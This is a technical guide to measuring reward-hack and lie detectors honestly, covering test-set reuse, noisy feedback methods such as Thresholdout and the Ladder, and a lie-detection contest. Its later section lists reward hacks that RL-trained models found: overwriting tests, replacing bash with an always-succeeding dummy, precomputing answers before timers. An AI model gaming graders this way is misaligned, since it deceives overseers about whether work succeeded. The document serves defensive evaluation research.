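The final detector is still 50% accurate on new cases, the same as chance, but it scores about 60% on the test set if k = 100 and about 79% if k = 1,000.

These figures follow from two short calculations. The accuracy of a random detector on n cases has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 1.58 points for 1,000 cases. The average distance from the middle of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. After step 2, every detector is on the lucky side of 50%, so its average accuracy on the test set is

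1/2 + √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

For n = 1,000, this is 51.26%.

Now consider the vote on a single test case. With 100 detectors, the expected number of correct votes is 51.26, and the standard deviation is about 5. The majority is right if more than 50 votes are correct, and 50 is 0.25 standard deviations below the expected number. A bell curve has 60% of its area above that point. With 1,000 detectors, the expected number is 512.6 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so the majority threshold is 0.80 standard deviations below the expected number, and the vote is right 79% of the time. In general, if Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations,

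apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

When k is much smaller than n, this is about 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n), so the error grows with √k instead of √(log k).

| Detectors scored (k) | Margin of error if all were fixed in advance | Apparent accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 53% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 60% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 79% |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 99% |

Blum and Hardt describe a slightly weaker version of this attack, which discards the detectors that do worse than chance instead of reversing them. By the same calculation, it would score about 57% with 100 queries and 71% with 1,000. They simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the score on a public leaderboard. The attack steadily raised that score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

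The developer in this example looked at the scores only once, after choosing all k random detectors. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, prove that an attacker who fixes every query in advance in the same way can overfit the test set almost as much as possible, as long as the final prediction depends on the answers.

A well-meaning developer could easily take the same step, because combining detectors according to their scores is a standard way to improve accuracy. If a team used 1,000 test cases to choose the sign of each of 88 independent, useless readouts, a majority vote of those readouts would score about 59% on the same cases. Jiang and colleagues started with 88 readouts, but real readouts overlap, so the inflation would be smaller.

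*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives another example, which resembles how researchers build probes and steering directions. Each of n cases consists of d independent random numbers with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. An analyst checks whether each number's average in the sample is positive or negative, then builds a direction of length one that gives every number equal weight with the matching sign. The true average along this direction is zero, but the expected average in the sample used to build it is √(2d/(πn)), the same expression as in the majority vote with d in place of k. For 1,000 cases with 4,096 activations each, that is 1.6 standard deviations, which would look like a strong effect.

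### Why noisy answers help

Developers could avoid the problem by using a fresh test set for every decision, but they would soon run out of data. Dwork and colleagues showed that a *keeper*, who holds the test set and answers questions about it, can reliably answer many more questions with the same amount of data by adding random noise to the answers.

They study *statistical queries*, which ask for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1 over the whole population, such as the share of hacks that a detector would flag. The keeper has only a sample and must give answers within α of the true value. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare how many cases the keeper needs, ignoring constants and smaller factors:

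| Queries and answers | Cases needed for k queries | Increase when k goes from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| fixed in advance, exact answers | log(k) / α² | 2 times |
| adaptive, exact answers | k / α² | 100 times |
| adaptive, noisy answers | √k / α² | 10 times |

The noise works because it makes the result *stable*, meaning that it hardly depends on any single test case. Dwork and colleagues use a form of stability called *differential privacy*, which researchers developed to protect people's records. A procedure has privacy level ε if replacing any one case changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

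This prevents overfitting because replacing one test case with a fresh one from the same population would barely change the developers' chance of ending up with any particular detector. Their final detector therefore does about as well, on average, on the original case as on a case that was never in the test set. This is true of every test case, so it is also true of the average score. The expected gap between the test score and the true score is at most e^ε − 1, or about 5 percentage points if ε = 0.05. In the majority-vote example, by contrast, exact scores let the final detector depend on hundreds of small chance patterns in the test set.

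Kinds of stability other than differential privacy also prevent overfitting in a single analysis. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), a survey, explains that two properties make differential privacy useful for a sequence of analyses. Whatever developers do with private answers, the result is still private, so the keeper does not need to know how they choose their next detector. Privacy losses also add up predictably, so the keeper can work out how much protection remains after many queries.

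A rough calculation shows where √k comes from:

1. One case can change an average by at most 1/n. To give an answer a privacy level of ε₀, the keeper needs noise of about 1/(nε₀).
2. After k answers, the combined level is about √k × ε₀. It grows more slowly than k because the small leaks partly cancel, like steps in random directions.
3. To keep overfitting below α, the combined level must be about α, so ε₀ = α/√k.
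4. The noise in each answer is then √k/(nα). This must also be below α, which requires n to be at least √k/α².

The swapping argument only covers the average error, but a keeper wants every answer to be accurate with high probability. Bassily and colleagues prove this stronger guarantee with a thought experiment in which a monitor runs the whole procedure on many separate samples and picks the answer with the largest error. The monitor only processes private answers, so it is stable too, and the answer it picks cannot usually be far off. If ordinary runs often produced bad answers, the monitor would almost always find one, which would contradict its stability. Their proof also covers any measure that a single case can change by at most 1/n, which includes AUROC after rescaling if neither class is rare.

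Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 738 cases are enough to measure one fixed detector to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A theorem in Dwork and colleagues' paper gives the same guarantee for a detector chosen through a differentially private procedure, but it requires about 21,000 cases, before allowing for the noise in the answers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a team with 1,000 cases cannot rely on the theorem for that guarantee.

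Scoring detectors in batches is safer than adjusting the detector after every result, because developers need fewer test cases if they look at the answers only occasionally. Dwork and colleagues describe a method for which the number of cases grows with r log(k)/α², where r is the number of times the developers use earlier answers to choose new queries. A team that scores three batches of 100 detectors has r = 2, and larger batches would not change r.

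### Why no keeper can answer forever

Noise can't protect a test set indefinitely. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient keeper can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n². Efficient methods that use noise can already answer nearly that many, so the true limit is close to n². Both proofs assume, as most modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

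In the proofs, an analyst gradually works out which cases the keeper has, using a method for catching film pirates. A company gives every customer a copy with a different pattern of watermarks. Even if several customers mix their copies to hide the marks, the company can trace the mixed copy to at least one of them. In the proofs, the possible test cases are the customers, the keeper's sample is the pirates, and the answers to the queries are the mixed copy.

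Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to identify one case, then excludes it from later queries and starts again, so identifying almost all n cases takes about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman's analyst also excludes each case once it is identified but doesn't have to start again, so about n² queries are enough for the whole sample. Once the analyst knows the sample, they can easily ask a question for which it is unrepresentative. Encryption prevents the keeper from learning anything about cases outside the sample from the queries.

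An honest team is very unlikely to do this. The analyst in the proofs knows the population and designs every query to expose the sample drawn from it. The results also require data with many possible values, which transcripts and activations have. With only a few possible values, a moderate sample would represent the population well enough to answer any query. Dwork and colleagues found a method that can answer almost exponentially many queries, but its running time grows with the number of possible values, which is far too large for text.

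For a test set of 1,000 cases, n² is a million. A developer who receives exact scores could be badly misled after far fewer queries, as the majority vote showed with 1,000.

### Counting leaks in bits

Privacy is not the only way to limit what developers learn. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, also give a simpler guarantee based on the amount of information that reaches them. Suppose everything the developers learn from the test set fits into b bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. There are then at most 2^b different things that they could have learned, and so at most 2^b detectors that they could have built as a result. The union bound applies to this list of possible detectors, even though the developers build only one of them:

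P(misleading score) ≤ 2^b × P(misleading score for a detector fixed in advance)

Choosing the best of 290 fixed detectors takes log₂(290) ≈ 8.2 bits, so the factor 2^b is 290, the same as in the ordinary union bound.

The same paper combines this result with differential privacy through a measure called *max-information*. Max-information is the largest factor, in bits, by which seeing the outcome can raise the probability of any particular test set. With k bits of max-information, the probability of a misleading score rises by a factor of at most 2^k. For example, a procedure with a privacy level of 0.025 on 1,000 cases has at most 36 bits. If the cases are independent, the limit falls to about 2.3 bits, with an extra failure probability of 1%. Max-information adds up across successive steps, so a keeper can use noisy scores for some decisions and short answers for others.

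A worst-case measure is needed because a procedure can reveal very little about the test set on average and still occasionally reveal something that makes overfitting easy. Dwork and colleagues show that limiting mutual information, the usual measure of average leakage, is not enough to keep the chance of a bad result tiny.

### What designers already know

Dwork and colleagues apply their bound to analysts who query a dataset. They do not discuss designers who read reward hacks before building a detector, but the same reasoning applies. Any information about the test set that could have affected the designers' choices counts toward b, whether it reached them as a score, a summary or a transcript.

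With 1,000 independent test cases, the chance that the measured accuracy of a detector fixed in advance is off by more than 10 points is at most 2 exp(−20), about four in a billion. A leak of 20 bits multiplies this bound by about a million, to 0.4%, which is still acceptable. At 28 bits the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance of an error that large.

The type of feedback affects how quickly the bits add up. A yes-or-no answer to "Did the new version beat the old one?" gives one bit. An exact accuracy on 1,000 cases can take 1,001 values, so it gives about 10 bits. The 95% margin of error is 7.3 points after ten yes-or-no answers and 19.1 points after ten exact scores.

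The margin can be much larger when designers read the test cases. If reading them only settled eight design choices with three options each, the leak would be log₂(6,561), or 12.7 bits, and the margin would be 7.9 points. But designers also write prompts, labeling rules and example transcripts. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a 100-word description of the exploits could contain about 600 bits. The margin would then be 46 points, which is too wide to be useful when guessing would give 50% accuracy. The score's actual error may be smaller, but the bound can no longer rule out an error of 46 points.

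A claim about new exploit families rests on far fewer observations. Even with b = 0, the upper bound on the chance of an error above 10 points with 12 families is 2 exp(−0.24), or 1.57, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For an error above 30 points, the bound is 23%.

Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose for samples this small, and an exact formula gives a tighter bound when the detector has caught all 12 families. After a leak of b bits, the 95% lower bound on the share of families caught is the value of p for which 2^b × p¹² = 0.05.

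| Bits learned about the test set | Margin of error, 1,000 independent cases | Lower bound after passing on 12 of 12 families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points | 78% |
| 1 | 4.7 points | 74% |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 44% |
| 38 | 12.3 points | 9% |
| 100 | 19.1 points | 0.2% |

Ten bits barely weaken the guarantee for the larger sample but remove almost half of it for the smaller one. Designers would learn 38 bits from a list of the 12 families in the test, if the tester had chosen them from the 54 exploit categories of Deshpande and colleagues. The bound becomes so weak at 38 bits because designers with that list could write a separate rule for each family. Their detector would pass every test but might work on only 12 of the 54 categories, or 22%.

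Adding noise to the scores or limiting the number of queries, even to one, wouldn't help, because the designers learned about the exploit families by reading about them, not from the scores. These methods guarantee only that when developers repeatedly query a fresh sample, the measured score stays close to the true score on the population from which the sample came.

A fresh sample of familiar exploits doesn't solve this either. Even if the keeper followed every rule for noise and queries, the score would measure performance only on familiar exploits, so it couldn't support a claim about new families of exploits.

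General knowledge of reward hacking is less of a problem. Designers can study as many hacks as they like if, after they have frozen the detector, the tester independently chooses the test families from the population that the claim describes. The designers' knowledge then doesn't depend on which families the tester drew, so b = 0. The designers may have read about some of those families, which is fair if the claim covers all families. If it covers only new ones, the tester has to exclude the families that the designers already knew.

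### Why famous benchmarks held up better

These bounds describe the worst case, and experience with large benchmarks has been much better. Researchers have published hundreds of results on the 50,000-image test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and have probably queried it thousands of times. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that the best models still did well on newly collected images in replications by Recht and colleagues. Acharya and Suresh report that Recht and colleagues found a negligible effect from adaptivity.

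Kaggle's prediction contests provide another check. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout a contest, and a hidden part determines the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2015 that comparing scores on the two parts frequently revealed significant overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) later compared the rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The 2019 study is better evidence about the typical contest, although overfitting may have been severe in individual contests.

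Blum and Hardt examined a contest with 200 teams, 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test cases. The public and final scores differed by no more than chance would explain, and the public scores were, if anything, slightly worse. In a two-class contest of that size, the majority-vote trick could have raised the apparent accuracy of random guesses to about 71%.

There are several likely reasons for the difference between theory and practice, and some of them apply to hack detectors.

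**Most developers are not attacking the test set.** Blum and Hardt suggest that many competitors only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best. This is close to the rule that Blum and Hardt propose for leaderboards, and it means competitors learn very little from each query. A careful team testing a hack detector would benefit in the same way, but a team that lets an AI agent optimize the score might not. An agent that sees 100 exact scores on 1,000 two-class cases has enough information to raise the apparent accuracy of random guesses to 60%, and it could do so by accident if it combined its best-scoring detectors.

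**Competing models make similar mistakes.** In the contest that Blum and Hardt examined, the best submissions seem to have failed on roughly the same cases. A thousand similar models reveal much less about the test set than a thousand random guesses. Versions of one detector are usually similar too, which probably limits how far a reused test set can mislead developers of hack detectors.

**ImageNet has 1,000 classes.** Feldman and colleagues prove that, after k queries to a test set of n examples with m classes, the worst-case error is roughly √(k/(mn)) when k is small. An attacker therefore needs at least m times as many queries to cause the same error. Acharya and Suresh later showed that an efficient attack can reach this limit. With more classes, the scores of random guesses vary less, which gives an attacker less to exploit. On 50,000 images, the standard deviation of a random guesser's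 accuracy is 0.22 points with two classes but only 0.014 points with 1,000.

An attacker who already has a good model can narrow each image down to a few likely classes. Even so, the best attack Feldman and colleagues found raised the ImageNet score by only about 3 points after 5,000 queries. The majority vote would gain about 10 points on a two-class test set of the same size. Reward-hacking detectors normally have two classes, hack and honest, so they don't get the protection that having many classes gives.

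**Good models leave little room for improvement.** Feldman and colleagues recommend treating n as the number of cases that are hard to classify. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test cases and guesses on the other 100, for an accuracy of 95%. Applying the majority vote to only those 100 cases would raise the apparent accuracy to about 97.9% after 100 queries. That gain of about 2.9 points is smaller than the 10 points available to someone who starts by guessing, but it would cut the apparent error rate from 5% to 2.1%, which could decide whether a company deploys the detector.

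Reusing a test set misleads less when the set is large, as standard benchmarks are. 100 queries could inflate the measured accuracy of two-class detectors with no real signal by about 10 points on 1,000 cases, but by only 1.4 points on 50,000. Datasets of reward hacks are often closer to 1,000 cases, and those with many transcripts may contain only a few exploit families.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) discusses the broader complaint that researchers may overfit to a benchmark over time by building models that exploit accidental features of its data. The replications with new images and Kaggle's hidden cases are good evidence that repeated queries did little harm in those settings, but they would not reveal every such problem, because the new test data came from the same source as the old or followed the same procedure. For a hack detector, the equivalent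 check would use new examples of the same exploit families, and a good result would not show that the detector works on other families.

*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one for development. This is practical for a team with thousands of independent cases. A team with 12 new exploit families could divide them into three test sets of four, but a perfect score on four families supports a lower bound of only 47%. If the team can't find more families, it should develop the detector on other data and score it once on all 12.

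## Give limited feedback from a hidden test set

Scoring a detector only once is the safest way to use a small test set, but a team that spends months building one usually wants feedback before it is finished. The team can get that feedback from a *sequestered test set*, which the designers cannot read. They can query it only through a keeper, who decides how much of each result to share.

### Thresholdout

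Designers already have a score from their own data, so a keeper could speak up only when that score is wrong. Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called *Thresholdout*. The keeper first chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B, then does the following:

1. Add random noise with an average size of 2σ to T.
2. When a new version of the detector arrives, check the budget. If none is left, refuse to answer.
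3. Calculate the version's score on the training set and on the hidden set, and take the difference.
4. Add fresh noise, with an average size of 4σ, to the noisy threshold. If the difference is no larger than this limit, answer with the training score. This costs nothing.
5. If the difference is larger, answer with the hidden score plus noise with an average size of σ. Subtract one from the budget and draw new noise for step 1.

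The score can be any average between 0 and 1, such as accuracy or the share of hacks flagged. Without noise on the threshold, designers could work out a hidden score by submitting slightly different versions and noting when the type of answer changed.

When the two scores agree, the designers learn only that they agree, so these answers reveal very little about the test set. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases n, as long as the number of disagreements stays well below n². A keeper who cares only about inflated scores can count a disagreement toward this limit only when the training score is higher, which leaves room for more queries.

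The "training score" can be any estimate the designers supply. For a probe, it should come from separate development data, because a probe can score almost 100% on the examples used to fit it.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new cases. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them in a vote. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. When the analyst could check the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, the classifier hardly overfitted to the holdout. The reported accuracy could still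 be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the training and holdout scores are that close.

In another run, 20 of the numbers carried a weak signal, which allowed an accuracy of about 61% at best. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so its noise did not hide the signal.

### The Ladder

Designers often only want to know whether a new version beats their best one so far. Blum and Hardt built the *Ladder* around this question. The keeper chooses a step size η and follows three rules:

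1. Score the new version on the hidden set.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than η, release the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, repeat the best released score.

Two versions that fall short get the same answer, even if one is much worse than the other. Blum and Hardt prove that, after t submissions, the released score is probably close to the true score of the best version submitted:

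P(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

With η = ε = 0.05, about 27,000 hidden cases are enough to keep the error below 10 points with 95% confidence after five submissions, and about 81,000 after a million. The number of cases needed grows slowly because a score that rises in steps of at least 5 points can rise only about 20 times, so designers learn almost nothing from most submissions. The cryptographic limit of about n² queries does not apply because the keeper never has to estimate the scores of weaker versions.

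A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also describe a version that calculates the step from the data. The keeper compares the new detector with the previous best case by case, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. If the two detectors get different results on 40 of 1,000 cases, the new one has to classify at least seven more cases correctly than the old one. If they differ on 400, it needs about 20 more.

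Blum and Hardt tested this version against a majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the submissions that had raised the score. The attack inflated the final score no more than you would expect from the luckiest random submission. They also replayed the 1,785 submissions from the Kaggle contest described above, and the Ladder ranked the top ten in almost the same order as Kaggle had.

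The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, ignoring smaller factors. Four designers who share their results would do better to share one Ladder, since using four would require about four times as many cases.

### Five queries about one hack detector

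In this made-up example, a keeper has 1,000 hidden responses, half of them hacks. The hacks come from familiar exploit families, but the programming problems are new. The keeper uses Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, a noise rate of 0.5 points and a budget of two. The last column gives the answers from a Ladder with a one-point step. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Version of the detector | Development score | Hidden score | Limit on the difference, after noise | Thresholdout answer | Ladder answer |
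|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First probe | 93.0 | 91.2 | 3.5 | 93.0 | 91 |
| 2. Different layer | 96.0 | 90.1 | 5.0 | 90.7 | 91 |
| 3. More varied training examples | 94.5 | 92.6 | 4.8 | 94.5 | 93 |
| 4. Maximum pooling | 95.0 | 91.3 | 2.6 | 90.9 | 93 |
| 5. Learned token weights | 96.2 | 93.4 | – | none | 93 |

The designers see their own development scores and the keeper's answers, but not the hidden scores or the limits. With Thresholdout, they learn the following:

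1. The first probe's hidden score is probably within a few points of 93.0. They do not learn that it is 91.2.
2. The new layer mainly suited the development data, and the true score is nearer 91 than 96. This answer uses half the budget.
3. The third version's score of 94.5 is roughly right. They still can't be sure that it beats the first version, because either score could be off by several points.
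4. The fourth version also looks worse on hidden data. The difference was only 3.7 points, but the noise had lowered the limit to 2.6, so this answer uses up the budget.
5. They learn nothing about the fifth version, although it is the best.

The Ladder is more useful for choosing among these versions. It shows that the third is an improvement and that no other version is clearly better. It doesn't show the fifth version's gain of 0.8 points, but that gain is only about one standard error for a score of 93% on 1,000 cases.

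Thresholdout's privacy level here is at most 2B/(σn) = 4/(0.005 × 1,000) = 0.8. At 0.8, the previous section's bound on overfitting exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the level to 0.05 would take 16,000 cases. Thresholdout may still help in practice, as it did on the random data, where the settings were too loose for the proof to apply.

Limited feedback would help much less if the hidden cases came from new exploit families. The development score would then be wrong for almost every version, and the designers would use up their budget on the first two queries.

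### Simpler ways to limit feedback

For a handful of queries, simpler methods give stronger guarantees. Suppose a team will submit five versions and wants every hidden score to be within 10 points of the true score, with 95% confidence. Let N be the number of different detectors the team could end up submitting, counting every possible series of answers. The union bound requires 2N exp(−2 × 0.1² × n) = 0.05, so

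n = 50 ln(40N)

With pass/fail answers, for example, the first version is fixed, the second can depend on one answer, the third on two, and so on. For five versions, N = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31.

| What the keeper tells the designers | N | Independent hidden cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| one score, for the final version only | 1 | 185 |
| pass or fail, for each of five versions | 31 | 357 |
| the best score so far, in 5-point steps (the Ladder) | 12,650 | 657 |
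| every score, rounded to the nearest 5 points | 204,205 | 796 |
| every exact score, with a fresh test set each time | 5 | 1,325 (five sets of 265) |
| every exact score, on the same test set | about 8 trillion | 1,669 |

By comparison, Dwork and colleagues' theorem for Thresholdout requires about 1.8 million cases for five queries and a budget of two. It requires only about three times as many cases for a million queries, so the theorem is useful for very large numbers of queries but not for five.

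**One final query** needs the fewest cases, but a simple mistake, such as reading the wrong layer, can waste the whole test. Designers should first run the complete scoring program on a few practice cases.

**Pass/fail answers** suit a team that updates a working monitor and wants to check that it still flags, say, 90% of hidden hacks. The team can ask any yes-or-no question, including whether the monitor passes on every exploit family. Dwork and colleagues describe a variant, *SparseValidate*, that limits the number of failures. If the keeper stops answering after three failures, the first 99 queries have about 162,000 possible series of answers. That is equivalent to 17 bits of information, compared with 99 bits if any number of versions could fail.

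**Rotating test sets** lets designers read the old cases after each round and learn why the detector failed. A team can also give each dataset a fixed role. Anthropic does this with benchmarks for several alignment failures, including reward hacking. It uses some for "hill-climbing" (repeatedly improving against a score) and holds out others.

Hiding the cases without limiting the feedback gives less protection. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted submissions from September to November 2026, ran participants' code on data it had never released but returned a result for every submission. Participants could use each score to decide what to try next.

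### A public leaderboard and a private test

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, is a real example of a hidden test. According to Cadenza Labs' announcement, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the organizers assigned nine independent teams to build the datasets. Competitors submitted code, which the organizers ran, and the final ranking was to depend on the average AUROC across datasets the competitors had never seen.

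During the contest, a public leaderboard showed scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI, which entered a team, reports that competitors could submit every 30 minutes, which would allow 1,344 submissions in four weeks. If a leaderboard gave exact accuracies on 400 two-class cases, a team could use the scores of 100 random submissions to combine them into a majority vote that gets about 65% of those cases right.

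Most teams stayed far below that limit. Of the 30 that signed up, 19 submitted anything, and only three did so in the first week. EleutherAI's two researchers, with help from coding agents, built about 290 detector modules but tested many of them on their own data. They had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. Most of their submissions tested hypotheses they had written down in advance.

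The leaderboard could show which methods worked on Iris and Notus, but the Iris scores soon became uninformative. One of the organizers' baselines, a language-model judge, already averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on Iris, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for the three model families in Notus. By the second week, EleutherAI had reached 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus, so most of the remaining room for improvement was on Notus.

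After the third week, the organizers changed the ranking metric from balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers) to AUROC. The baseline judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.821 on Iris, but it looked much closer to perfect when measured by AUROC. After the change, a badly chosen threshold no longer lowered a team's rank.

A misleading leaderboard result also influenced other teams. In the first week, an entry with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 led EleutherAI to concentrate on methods that read only the text. The organizers later disqualified the entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. A keeper should therefore check that a submission follows the rules before releasing its score.

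EleutherAI led for most of the month. On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook it on both leaderboards, with AUROCs of roughly 0.97 for methods that could use the model's internals and 0.95 for text-only methods. By then, EleutherAI had concluded that two submissions a few thousandths apart on the leaderboard could perform very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. It had built 28 test distributions of its own, with 6,168 cases in total, to look for such differences.

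### The private results

The final scores were lower. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared their own detectors with the 30 published entries on eight of the ten private datasets in *The Geometry of Lies*. The top entry averaged an AUROC of 0.868 across those eight. Among methods with access to internals, the best AUROC on each dataset ranged from 0.992 to 0.610, with the lowest on transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players deceive one another.

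Overfitting may not explain the whole drop from 0.97 to 0.868. The private datasets contained different kinds of lie, so scores could have fallen even if nobody had seen the leaderboard. To separate the two causes, the organizers would also have needed fresh cases from the same sources as Iris and Notus. A lower score on those would indicate overfitting to the leaderboard, and any further drop on the private datasets would reflect the change in the type of lie. Whoever maintains a hidden test set of reward hacks can make the same comparison, using new cases from old exploit families and cases from new families.

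The private ranking was also less precise than it looked. The datasets had between 154 and 400 cases, and one contained only 26 lies. Al Zami and colleagues' main detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th, but their interval for its rank ran from 13th to 20th. That interval accounts only for the choice of cases within each dataset, and a different choice of datasets could have changed the ranking more.

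Their work also shows why a detector should be frozen before a hidden test. Before reading any test case, they fixed their protocol, including which detector would count as the main result, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the protocol. Several of their secondary versions did better than the main one, and the best would have ranked third. If they had chosen the version after seeing the scores, they could have reported third place instead of 16th. Team JSR, one of the competing teams, froze its detector in a similar way. Its *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* is a public copy of the exact file it submitted, with a fingerprint that lets the organizers check that the file hasn't changed.

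The keeper of a hidden test set can also make mistakes. The organizers corrected their starter kit on July 22, four days before the planned deadline. Al Zami and colleagues could not establish whether the fine-tuning of some models had been applied when their activations were collected for the official tests. If not, the detectors were tested on activations from the original model instead of the one that lied. Before accepting submissions, a keeper should run a detector with a known result through the whole system.

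### Few cases, related cases and keepers who are also designers

The case counts in the table above assume that the cases are independent. Suppose a hidden set contains 1,200 hacks, 100 from each of 12 exploit families. Replacing one hack changes the detection rate by at most 0.08 percentage points, but replacing a whole family can change it by 8.3 points. The keeper would need 100 times as much noise to hide a family's influence as well as Thresholdout hides that of one case. A noise rate of 0.5 points would become 50 points, which would make the answers useless.

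Even short answers can greatly weaken a claim about families. If the keeper tells the designers which of 12 families the first version failed on, the designers can learn up to 12 bits. If the second version then succeeds on all 12, the result supports a lower bound of only 39% on its success rate across families. With so few families, the keeper should usually give no feedback until the final test.

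These procedures all fail if the keeper also designs the detector, because that person has read the hidden hacks. A separate keeper who talks to the designers every day can also leak information, for example by asking whether they are sure about a particular layer. Keepers can also bias the result by correcting doubtful labels only on examples the detector has missed.

A small team can reduce these risks by asking someone outside the project to collect and label the cases, and by fixing the labels before the first query. A program can then do the scoring and return only the agreed answer, because error messages and detailed output can reveal the cases. If nobody outside the project is available, the designers can freeze the detector before collecting the test cases, so that what they learn from the cases can't affect it.

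## Obtain hacks that the designers have not seen

The surest way to get hacks that had no influence on a detector's design is to freeze the detector and then train a new model. This is the strongest test of a claim about new exploit families, but it is the most expensive, and the new model may not produce any hacks to score. Cheaper methods use hacks that somebody has already found, and they work only if the designers have not seen those hacks.

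### Freeze the detector, then train a new model

1. The designers fix the claim and the detector's weights, threshold and scoring code, then publish a digital fingerprint of the files, called a hash. The hash proves what they froze without revealing how the detector works.
2. People who did not work on the detector build or choose new training environments.
3. They train a model by RL, with no prompt or example that points to a hack, and save its responses throughout training.
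4. They label the hacks and group them into families without seeing the detector's scores.
5. They run the frozen detector once and report the result for every family.

To test a probe on a different model, the designers instead have to freeze the code that produces the training examples, chooses the layer and sets the threshold. Someone then runs this code on the new model without adjusting it.

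RL can produce a wide range of hacks without any hint that they exist. In 2026, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 by RL alone on a large and varied set of hackable coding environments. The hacks that emerged included:

- overwriting the tests
- reading the expected outputs and returning them
- ending the process with a success code
- returning objects that compare as equal to everything
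- substituting the model's own modules for Python's
- replacing system programs
- computing answers before a timer started

A designer who had studied only the three pytest holes would recognize two of these.

Some of the hacks surprised the people who built the environments. In one environment, GPT-OSS could not overwrite or special-case many of the tests, so the builders expected it to have to reason carefully to get around them. Instead, it replaced the bash program with a dummy that always exits with code 0. The builders kept another environment out of training and used it to see whether the model would take more processors than it was allowed. The model found a different hack. It did long calculations in advance and reused the results while the timer ran.

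The bash replacement is also hard to group. Like the process exit, it works because the grader relies on an exit code, but the model tampers with a different program. Testers could reasonably count it as a new family or as a variant of an old one.

The test yields nothing if the model doesn't learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make Qwen 3 models hack through RL, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one of its training environments in the 2026 runs, Kimi never found a hack.

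Testers are more likely to obtain new hacks if they choose a model that learns to hack easily. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 of its exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS-20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B. Asking the model to hack is quicker, but the hacks would no longer be RL-emergent, and testers would have to state this in their claim.

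Testers should also budget for several runs, since one run may produce thousands of hacks from only one or two families.

### Have a separate team produce the hacks

A separate team can collect hacks while the designers are still working, so nobody has to wait for a training run after the freeze. The Aletheia's Quest lie-detection contest did this. Its call for proposals, *Red Team*, from Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, offered each dataset team $10,000, up to $2,000 in computing, and another $15,000 for delivering a dataset that met an agreed specification. At those rates, the nine teams that Cadenza Labs announced would cost up to $243,000. A team accepted at the March 31 deadline had 11 weeks to finish.

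For reward hacks, the procedure could be:

1. The separate team and a keeper agree on what counts as a hack, how to group hacks into families and what format to use. The designers take no part in this.
2. The team trains models that hack and collects their responses, along with honest responses to the same problems.
3. It stores everything where the designers cannot read it. The contest required private storage and asked teams not to publish their datasets until it was over.
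4. It gives the keeper the transcripts, the trained models and a short report on how it checked the labels. The keeper needs the models to collect activations for probes.
5. The designers freeze the detector, and the keeper scores it.

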